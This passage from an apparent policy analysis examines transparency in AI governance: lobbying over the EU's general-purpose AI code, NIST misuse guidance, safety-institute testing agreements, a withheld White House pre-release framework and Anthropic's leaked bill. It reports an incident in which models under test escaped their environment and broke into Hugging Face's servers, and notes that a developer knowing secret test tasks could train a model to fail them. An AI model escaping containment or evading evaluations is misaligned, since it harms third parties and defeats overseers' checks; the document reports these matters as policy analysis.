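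Participants could do less in the working group meetings. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that they sent in questions beforehand and voted on them, and that the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during the meeting, so they reacted with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never got one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up later to find allies.

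Model developers could use these channels too, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported guest list. Insiders told the two campaign groups that the other participants never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were possible.

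Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the numbers, since nearly 400 organisations took part and only a little over 30 were on the list for the developer workshops. Developers would lose a vote on which questions to discuss, but in the workshops they met the code's chairs without the other stakeholders.

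In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet quotes a Commission spokesperson who denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offered developers and member states dedicated workshops but mentioned only a plan to invite civil society and other industries to additional ones.

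There were good reasons to meet developers separately, but those reasons do not explain why the other participants could not read the minutes. Developers know which tests they can run, and a voluntary code has little effect if nobody signs it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not obliged the AI Office to include civil society.

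The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. According to their sources, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups complained about the consultants to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. The investigation gives no example of a slanted summary, and a professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest.

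The process was most closed at the end. Comments on the third draft were due on 30 March 2025, and most participants saw no further text until the final version on 10 July. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had been meeting the Commission bilaterally and had exclusive access to the latest version. They do not name a source for this. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked for The Future Society, a non-profit that had criticised the third draft.

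No detailed rules governed how the code was drafted. The law professor Martin Ebers points out in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that an EU regulation sets procedures for harmonised standards, while the AI Act says only that the AI Office may invite stakeholders to help with a code. He adds that the office first planned to write the code behind closed doors and opened the process after criticism. He also says the European Parliament had no input, although the code's chairs list meetings with its representatives.

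### Four subjects in four texts

For each of four subjects, the table follows one clause from the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) to the final code.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Always a systemic risk | Always a systemic risk | Optional | Developer must consider it, then decides |
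| Outside testing before release | Required | Required in two situations | Required unless the model is safe enough | Required, with two exceptions |
| Public safety documents | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Model cards also accepted | Information, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary |
| Datasets from third parties | Check copyright before signing a contract | Seek assurances, check samples if needed | Ask whether the collector respected opt-outs | No specific duty |

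### Which risks developers must assess

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft the chairs merged automated research into loss of human oversight, which left five. In the third they moved discrimination from the list to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration".

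Child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent had never been on the main list. In the first draft, the chairs only asked how the code should deal with them. The second draft committed developers to considering them when looking for additional risks, and the third made that optional. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter from children's and digital rights groups, called this a downgrading. That is accurate for the change from the second draft to the third, but developers would have lost only a duty to consider these risks, since neither draft required them to treat the risks as systemic.

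In lobbying papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be moved to the optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw the papers. The companies may have made the same request to the chairs in the workshops, but outsiders cannot check this without the minutes.

Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the chairs' reasoning that the optional risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as data protection law. Another argument rests on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. On this argument, discrimination does not qualify because a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one.

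The groups behind the letter rejected both arguments. They wrote that developers help to create bias when they train a model, before anyone builds a product with it, and that the Act expects developers to assess such risks even if other companies have duties too. They also cited a 25 March letter from legislators who had negotiated the Act and read its definition more broadly. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, comments from a company invited to the developer workshops, also criticises the chairs' selection of main risks in the first and third drafts.

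The chairs partly reversed the change in the final text. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers must list possible risks from several broad types, including fundamental rights. The final chapter's examples include discrimination, child sexual abuse material and intimate images. But the code treats only four risks as always systemic: weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

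The first two drafts required developers to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, while the final text only requires them to consider it. For example, if employers used a model to rank job applicants and it consistently marked down women, its developer could conclude that the problem is not specific to the model's advanced capabilities and take no further action.

The reversal followed public criticism from campaigners and legislators and gave them part of what they wanted. But it happened in the private final stage, so outsiders cannot tell whose objections mattered. Industry did not get everything it asked for. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, included a request to make manipulation optional as well, but the chairs kept it on the main list.

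### Outside testing

Under the first draft, independent experts would have tested the most capable models before release. According to the chairs' notes on the second draft, developers said there were too few qualified testers and feared that outside testing would become a form of official approval. Some participants wanted the testing to be entirely voluntary, and others wanted it to be stricter.

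The chairs responded by requiring outside assessors only if a developer could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the model itself. A developer that looked in good faith and found nobody suitable could rely on its own staff. The chairs had heard from both sides, but the change from the first draft favoured developers.

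The third draft again made outside assessment the rule unless the model was "sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed this because developers would find it harder to exempt themselves, although it thought the safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the same draft as narrowing third-party evaluation, so even specialists disagreed about whether the clause had expanded or reduced outside assessment.

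The industry paper on the third draft repeated the request for outside testing to be voluntary, citing a recital of the Act that lets developers choose between internal and external testing. Ebers similarly argued that the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but not to bring in outsiders. He wrote that a code can explain the duties in an act of the EU legislature but cannot add new ones.

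The duty to obtain outside evaluation survived into the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), although developers had opposed it from the start and had better access to the chairs than anyone else. Its survival is the best evidence that they could not simply dictate the text. A developer can avoid outside evaluation only if its model is similarly safe to one already on the market or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The clause may still achieve less than it seems to, because if there are few qualified evaluators, the second exception could apply often.

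### Public safety documents

Under the first draft, developers would publish a framework explaining how they manage severe risks, and a report on each model. They could remove details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

The chairs wrote in the second draft that they had revised the clause "following provider feedback" that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. They said they had eased the requirement by allowing developers to redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft had already allowed that in almost the same words. The new concession let developers publish a model card, the shorter description that usually accompanies a release, instead of an edited report.

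The first draft would have required developers to send each report to the AI Office before release. They worried that this implied a need for approval, so the chairs moved the deadline to the day of release.

The European Commission's third draft went further in the same direction, requiring developers to publish information only where this was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The final text keeps that condition and asks for summaries. The public transparency requirements were a common complaint in industry. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper in the German register, called them excessive and a security risk. The first draft would not have made companies publish instructions for defeating their safeguards, which they have good reason to withhold.

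This is stronger evidence of influence than a lobbying paper, because the drafters themselves linked the request to the change. But "provider feedback" could mean either survey answers that anyone might have sent or remarks made in a private workshop.

### Copyright

One non-profit participant told the campaigners that developers' resistance to outside testing was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Much of the argument concerned datasets that developers get from other companies. The second draft asked developers to seek assurances that this data complied with copyright law, and to examine random samples if the assurances were not good enough.

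*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a third industry paper in the register, asked the chairs to delete this measure. It said the measure would in effect reverse the burden of proof, because developers would have to prove their own innocence. Google and Microsoft made the same complaint in the papers the campaigners saw.

In the third draft, the chairs reduced the duty on third-party datasets. Developers only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the data came from crawlers (programs that copy web pages) that obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website can tell crawlers to stay away. The final text has no separate duty on these datasets, so industry got, in two steps, what it had asked for.

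The same paper had proposed deleting a promise to ensure lawful access to protected works. That promise survived in a narrower form, which bars crawlers from getting around paywalls or similar barriers.

The dataset clause may have been removed for legal reasons rather than because of lobbying. Ebers had argued in April 2025 that neither this duty nor the one on infringing output had any basis in the Act. If the chairs or the Commission's lawyers agreed with him about datasets, they would have had to remove the clause regardless of who had complained. They did keep a clause on output, under which developers should use technical safeguards to minimise infringing material, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

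The third draft kept the ban on using models to infringe copyright, with an exemption for open-source models. The weaker promise of "reasonable efforts" replaced a different promise, to make best efforts to stop models from reproducing works they had been trained on. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl overstate the change when they report that "reasonable efforts" replaced the ban.

Authors lost some information, however. The second draft would have had developers publish the names of their crawlers and explain how they respected opt-outs. The third only had them take reasonable measures to let affected rightsholders obtain this information. Nina George, honorary president of the European Writers' Council, said that without a list of the works used, authors could not check whether developers had respected their opt-outs.

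### How much did the requests matter?

The companies clearly tried to weaken the code, and several clauses then changed in their favor. This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. The test also requires showing that the companies caused the changes and that the changes hurt the public, which is harder.

The second draft included performance indicators, such as the percentage of commitments for which a company had written down a procedure, with a target of 100%. An industry paper argued that the indicators would distract from safety and create perverse incentives, and the third draft dropped them all. A company could meet that target by writing documents without making its models any safer, so the code may have been technically better without it.

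The companies' most obvious source of power was that they could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that it would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. A civil society participant told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" without the big companies. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some EU officials came to treat signatures as the measure of success, which encouraged companies to use them as a bargaining tool. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code.

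As in the AI treaty talks, the threat did not depend on privacy, since Meta made it publicly. The private workshops plausibly helped developers explain which clauses mattered most and made it easier for them to ask for things that would have looked bad in public, such as less attention to discrimination, but neither effect is documented.

### Who signed

A day after the code came out, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI had committed to sign and Meta had refused, according to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

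Most of the large Western developers adopted the code, but it is less clear that they did so because of the concessions. The Act binds them whether or not they sign, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty.

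Suppose a developer would spend €14 million to show compliance in its own way. If following the code costs €10 million, the developer will sign anyway, so a concession that lowers the cost to €8 million doesn't gain a signature. If following the code costs €16 million, a concession that lowers it to €13 million leads the developer to sign. Outsiders do not know these costs, and a developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate them while the chairs are still drafting the code.

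The signatories accepted outside testing, which industry had fought to make voluntary, so the chairs did not need to concede that point to get them to sign. The copyright concessions did not persuade xAI to sign the copyright chapter, and Meta rejected the whole code. Google or OpenAI might have refused to sign if they had been asked to publish full reports or check their datasets, but the chairs dropped those clauses before any company had to choose.

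Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it realised, because it could give the code general validity through a further legal act even if the big companies refused to sign. Ebers argued that such an act can implement the law but not add to it, so the stricter the code became, the more vulnerable it would be in court.

### Since enforcement began

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until a year later. The Commission said that during that first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

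Four months of enforcement is not long enough to tell whether the signatories manage risks better than they would have without the code, or better than Meta does outside it. The changes on public disclosure also make this harder to judge. The AI Office receives the full reports on each model, but independent researchers may see only summaries, so they often can't check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions.

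### The code on marking AI-generated content

The Commission used a similar procedure for a later code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, such as deepfakes. Independent experts again led the drafting, and participants commented on successive versions. Work began in November 2025, and the first draft came out on 17 December. Participants had 37 days to comment, until 23 January, which was longer than in any round of the earlier code. The timetable allowed for two drafts before the final text, compared with three for the earlier code.

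One working group dealt with developers, who have to make their systems' output detectable, and the other with organisations that publish this output and may have to label it. A few large companies develop the leading models, but many organisations publish what the models produce, so a single refusal to sign matters much less among publishers. If the threat of refusal is what weakened the earlier code, the rules on detection should have softened more between drafts than the rules on labelling.

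## AI safety institutes and private agreements with developers

AI safety institutes publish draft guidance for public comment, but they test unreleased models under private agreements with the companies that build them. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. Neither can fine developers or require them to submit models for testing.

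### Two drafts of a guide on misuse

In July 2024 the US institute published the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, a voluntary guide for developers whose models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Guidance is exempt from notice-and-comment requirements, so NIST could have issued a final version without publishing a draft.

SIIA, the software trade association that opposed binding duties for companies in the AI treaty, asked NIST in its comments to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed for carrying them out. It also complained that the draft treated all powerful models alike. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked for a way to report misuse after release and for advice on networks of AI agents, where misuse can spread from one agent to others.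 Schuett, Williams and colleagues submitted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford.

NIST published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. It drew on feedback from more than 70 experts, according to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024, later updated). NIST announced that it had made changes based on the comments and added two appendices, which apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber attacks. The draft also gave more weight to marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it.

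Groups with different aims were pleased with the changes. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development and has IBM and Meta among its members, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for stricter safety rules, welcomed "several changes aligned with our earlier feedback", such as more detail on timelines, in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). These groups are judging their own influence, and several commenters may have asked for the same change. But both groups published their comments, so a researcher can compare each request with the two drafts.

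NIST took comments on the second draft of its misuse risk guidelines until 15 March 2025 (NIST, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) commented from a civil liberties perspective, and biosecurity specialists at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security submitted *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

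NIST wrote the guide under an executive order from President Biden. The guide lost its political backing when President Trump revoked that order, five days after the second draft appeared. According to Werner, it was still an active draft in August 2025, 13 months after the first version. The comments may have improved it, but an unfinished voluntary guide gives developers little reason to change what they do.

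### Early text for standards bodies

NIST has also tried inviting outside input before the first draft of a standard. In its "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025, staff collect views on a subject, publish an outline or early text, revise it, and then offer it to a private standards body as a starting point. The first subjects included documentation for AI models and datasets, and methods of testing AI systems.

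Experts on a committee such as JTC 21 could then start from a text that outsiders have already criticised, instead of from a company's internal policy. The standards body can still rewrite the text under its own rules and may keep its working papers private while doing so. A researcher could compare the zero draft with the eventual standard to measure how much the early consultation achieved.

The institute continued to consult in January 2026, when it asked for information on securing AI agents and sought comment on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmark tests of language models. Both consultations concern technical practice and do not address which models the government should examine before release or what should happen if a model does badly.

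### What outsiders know about the testing agreements

The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It said it would get access to major new models before and after their release, and would work with the companies on research into risks. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had added Google, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026. A spokesperson said the two original partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

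Announcements like these are a poor substitute for the agreements themselves. A critic would want to know how much time the testers get, whether a developer can delay publication, and who decides when the two sides disagree about a result. Outsiders also need both versions of the text to check what the parties changed when they renegotiated.

The British government has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are voluntary and mostly concern economic growth and public services, though they include general promises to work with the institute on safety. They contain little detail about how testing works.

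Both institutes have published some results. In late 2024 they jointly reported on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Earlier that year the British institute reported how vulnerable five leading models were, but it gave them colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell which company had made each one.

In the United States, CAISI may since have stopped publishing reports on its model reviews. In June 2026, Gizmodo cited a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause publication while they implemented a new executive order.

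### The White House framework

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a non-profit's lawsuit to obtain the framework, describes what is publicly known about it.

Officials had 60 days to create a "voluntary framework" with developers. A developer would ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the government would get exclusive access for up to 30 days, and some "trusted partners" would also get the model early. The order classifies the process for setting the threshold but does not classify the framework.

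The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and Just Security notes that the order does not invoke a statute that could support such a requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which suspended two of its models worldwide within ninety minutes. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that companies now have good reason to fear refusing a "voluntary" request.

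Developers saw a draft of the framework that was not shown to the public. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed it in Washington on 4 August, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported in September that officials had shared a draft and companies had sent edits. Even these companies relied largely on memory for what the framework contained.

People at the meetings leaked some of the content. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that Nvidia staff took part, and that the company's chief executive, who favors open models, had met the president and the commerce secretary the week before. Open models may have been left out because of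 lobbying. Officials may also have thought that the leading open models came from Chinese developers, who were unlikely to join. An outsider would need the drafts and the companies' edits to find out.

The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone would very probably have pointed out this gap in a public comment period, since the Center for Data Innovation had raised incident reporting after release with NIST two years earlier. Officials could still have refused to add a reporting process, and they may handle such incidents privately.

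Secrecy could reduce participation too. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for reviews they knew little about. The order's 60-day limit partly justifies the secrecy, but officials could have published the finished framework and taken comments for its next version.

### The refusal to release it

An unnamed White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

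In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed basic matters that were still unclear: which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 30 October the government refused to release any more. It did so despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the 60 pages it withheld:

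| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

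The national security exemption applies to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework afterwards, or the remark may have been careless. The claim about deliberation is also questionable, because that exemption mainly protects discussion inside government and officials had discussed the text with companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

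### Dangerous detail, trade secrets and bargaining

The government defends secrecy on the combined grounds that publication might help an attacker, expose a company's business secrets, or make it harder for officials to negotiate and discuss ideas freely. Each reason justifies withholding different parts of a testing rule.

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and a new model completes 52. The threshold is 40, the test method includes the tasks and how testers run them, and the result is 52.

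| Part of the rule | Dangerous detail | Trade secrets | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Rarely | No | Until officials settle it |
| Test method | Yes, for the tasks themselves | Only for a developer's own tools | Until officials settle it |
| Test result | Yes, for weaknesses nobody has fixed | Sometimes, before release | No |

Officials have a strong security reason to hide the tasks. An attacker might learn from them, and a developer who knew them could train a model to fail exactly those 100 while keeping its other hacking skills. Neither could do much with the numbers 40 and 52. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, they can wait to publish it until the developer has fixed it, as CAISI did in 2025 with weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

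A published threshold can invite evasion. Tech Policy Press points out that developers can keep just below a threshold based on computing power, or improve a model afterwards with methods that need little computing. But a secret threshold prevents this only if developers do not know it either. A government might also want to hide from foreign rivals which abilities worry it most, which could justify classifying some details of a threshold.

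Trade secrecy protects information that belongs to a company, such as its internal testing tools or the abilities of an unreleased model. Information about a model's abilities loses most of its value at launch, when rivals can try the model themselves. A threshold applies to every company, so it isn't any one company's trade secret.

Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is a harder question. The government says the list comes from confidential customer lists, which a rival could use to poach customers. But it also records a government decision about who gets a powerful model first. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's. Officials could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each sector without naming a customer.

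Models of negotiation suggest a reason to keep drafts private while officials bargain with developers, but that reason no longer applies once officials have made their decision. Suppose they planned a threshold of 40 tasks and raised it to 60 after talking to developers. The model that completed 52 tasks would then not need the extra safeguards. Publishing the final threshold would let outsiders object that 60 was too high, and publishing the original as well would let them ask why officials had changed it.

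The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but argues that hiding the rest makes people suspect favoritism whether the government approves or blocks a model. The government told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out any part of the records for release. It is hard to believe that every sentence of a seven-page framework would help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets, especially the sentences that tell developers how to take part.

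### Access in confidence

The institutes can argue that developers grant access only in confidence. The institutes have no power to demand an unreleased model, so a company that feared publicity could stop cooperating, and the government would know less about the risks. The British institute has said it will publish only some results and hold back proprietary or sensitive information.

This is a good argument for keeping confidential what testers learn about a particular product. It is a much weaker reason to hide the terms of the agreement, since a clause on who decides what to publish reveals nothing about a model. It does not justify secrecy for a rule that applies to many companies.

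Developers may also tolerate more disclosure than the argument assumes. About six weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on it. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. OpenAI had a reputation to repair, so it might be less open about a routine test that went badly. Even so, outsiders learned far more about this failure than they have about the government's reviews.

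In the United States, officials rather than developers reportedly ordered the pause in CAISI's reports. Refusing access would also be risky for American developers now that they have seen the export controls on Anthropic. The British institute has a better case for promising confidentiality because it relies on goodwill.

But an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about the last one, or to write guidance the developer would dislike. A published agreement that let the institute release a summary without the developer's consent would reduce that pressure.

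Companies may soon write more of the rules themselves. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before release and incident reporting. The companies say they modelled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees that body and no agency has a similar role over the new one. Freedom of information law generally covers only government agencies, so a group like Protect Democracy could not use it to request a private authority's drafts.

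### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own and said it reflected proposals the company had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

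The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) also reported. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. Independent evaluators would check developers' models, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

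Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) found in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

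The court procedure drew as much criticism. Judges would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the bill did not require judges to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The bill would also override some state AI laws and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models under the bill, so only Congress could tighten the rules later.

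Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better provisions on company security and ways of handling models that escape or that automate AI research. But he thought the draft's faults mattered much more.

Anthropic responded within three days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said the new wording would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

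He promised less on the other points. He said the damage and casualty thresholds came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He defended a meaningful court test because the power to halt a model could be abused, but agreed that the test must not be so strict that the government could never use the power. Mowshowitz replied that officials should be able to block a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, since some mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible.

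### What one leak can show

The leak let outsiders compare a company's public position with the legal text it was offering lawmakers. Anthropic had said for years that federal law should override state AI safety laws only if it set a very strong national standard. Cimino himself said the wording on state laws needed to change to match the company's published proposals. The specialists found the problem within days, and the company promised to fix it.

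This is good evidence that exposure can improve the wording of a private draft. Public criticism is the likely cause because the response came quickly, though congressional staff might have raised the same objection in private. The company promised to rewrite the clause, but only the next version could show whether it did so and whether the new clause was better.

The leak is much weaker evidence that companies write AI law. Cimino said Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas written as a bill. Sharing the draft does not prove that any lawmaker used it, and if its thresholds appeared in a later bill, they could have come directly from California law.

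The leak also doesn't show whether Anthropic asked for more than its rivals did. Other developers may have circulated weaker or stronger bills that nobody passed to a reporter. Cimino also said the draft left out some things the company would like in law, so it may be a poor guide to Anthropic's preferences. Mowshowitz accepts that a circulated bill is not a full wish list, but worries that lawmakers would treat it as a template and start bargaining from there.

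Companies might respond to leaks by putting less in writing, as lobbyists might if their meetings were logged. Regularly disclosing the drafts that lobbyists give to lawmakers would treat companies more evenly than leaks do, but it would miss requests made only in conversation.
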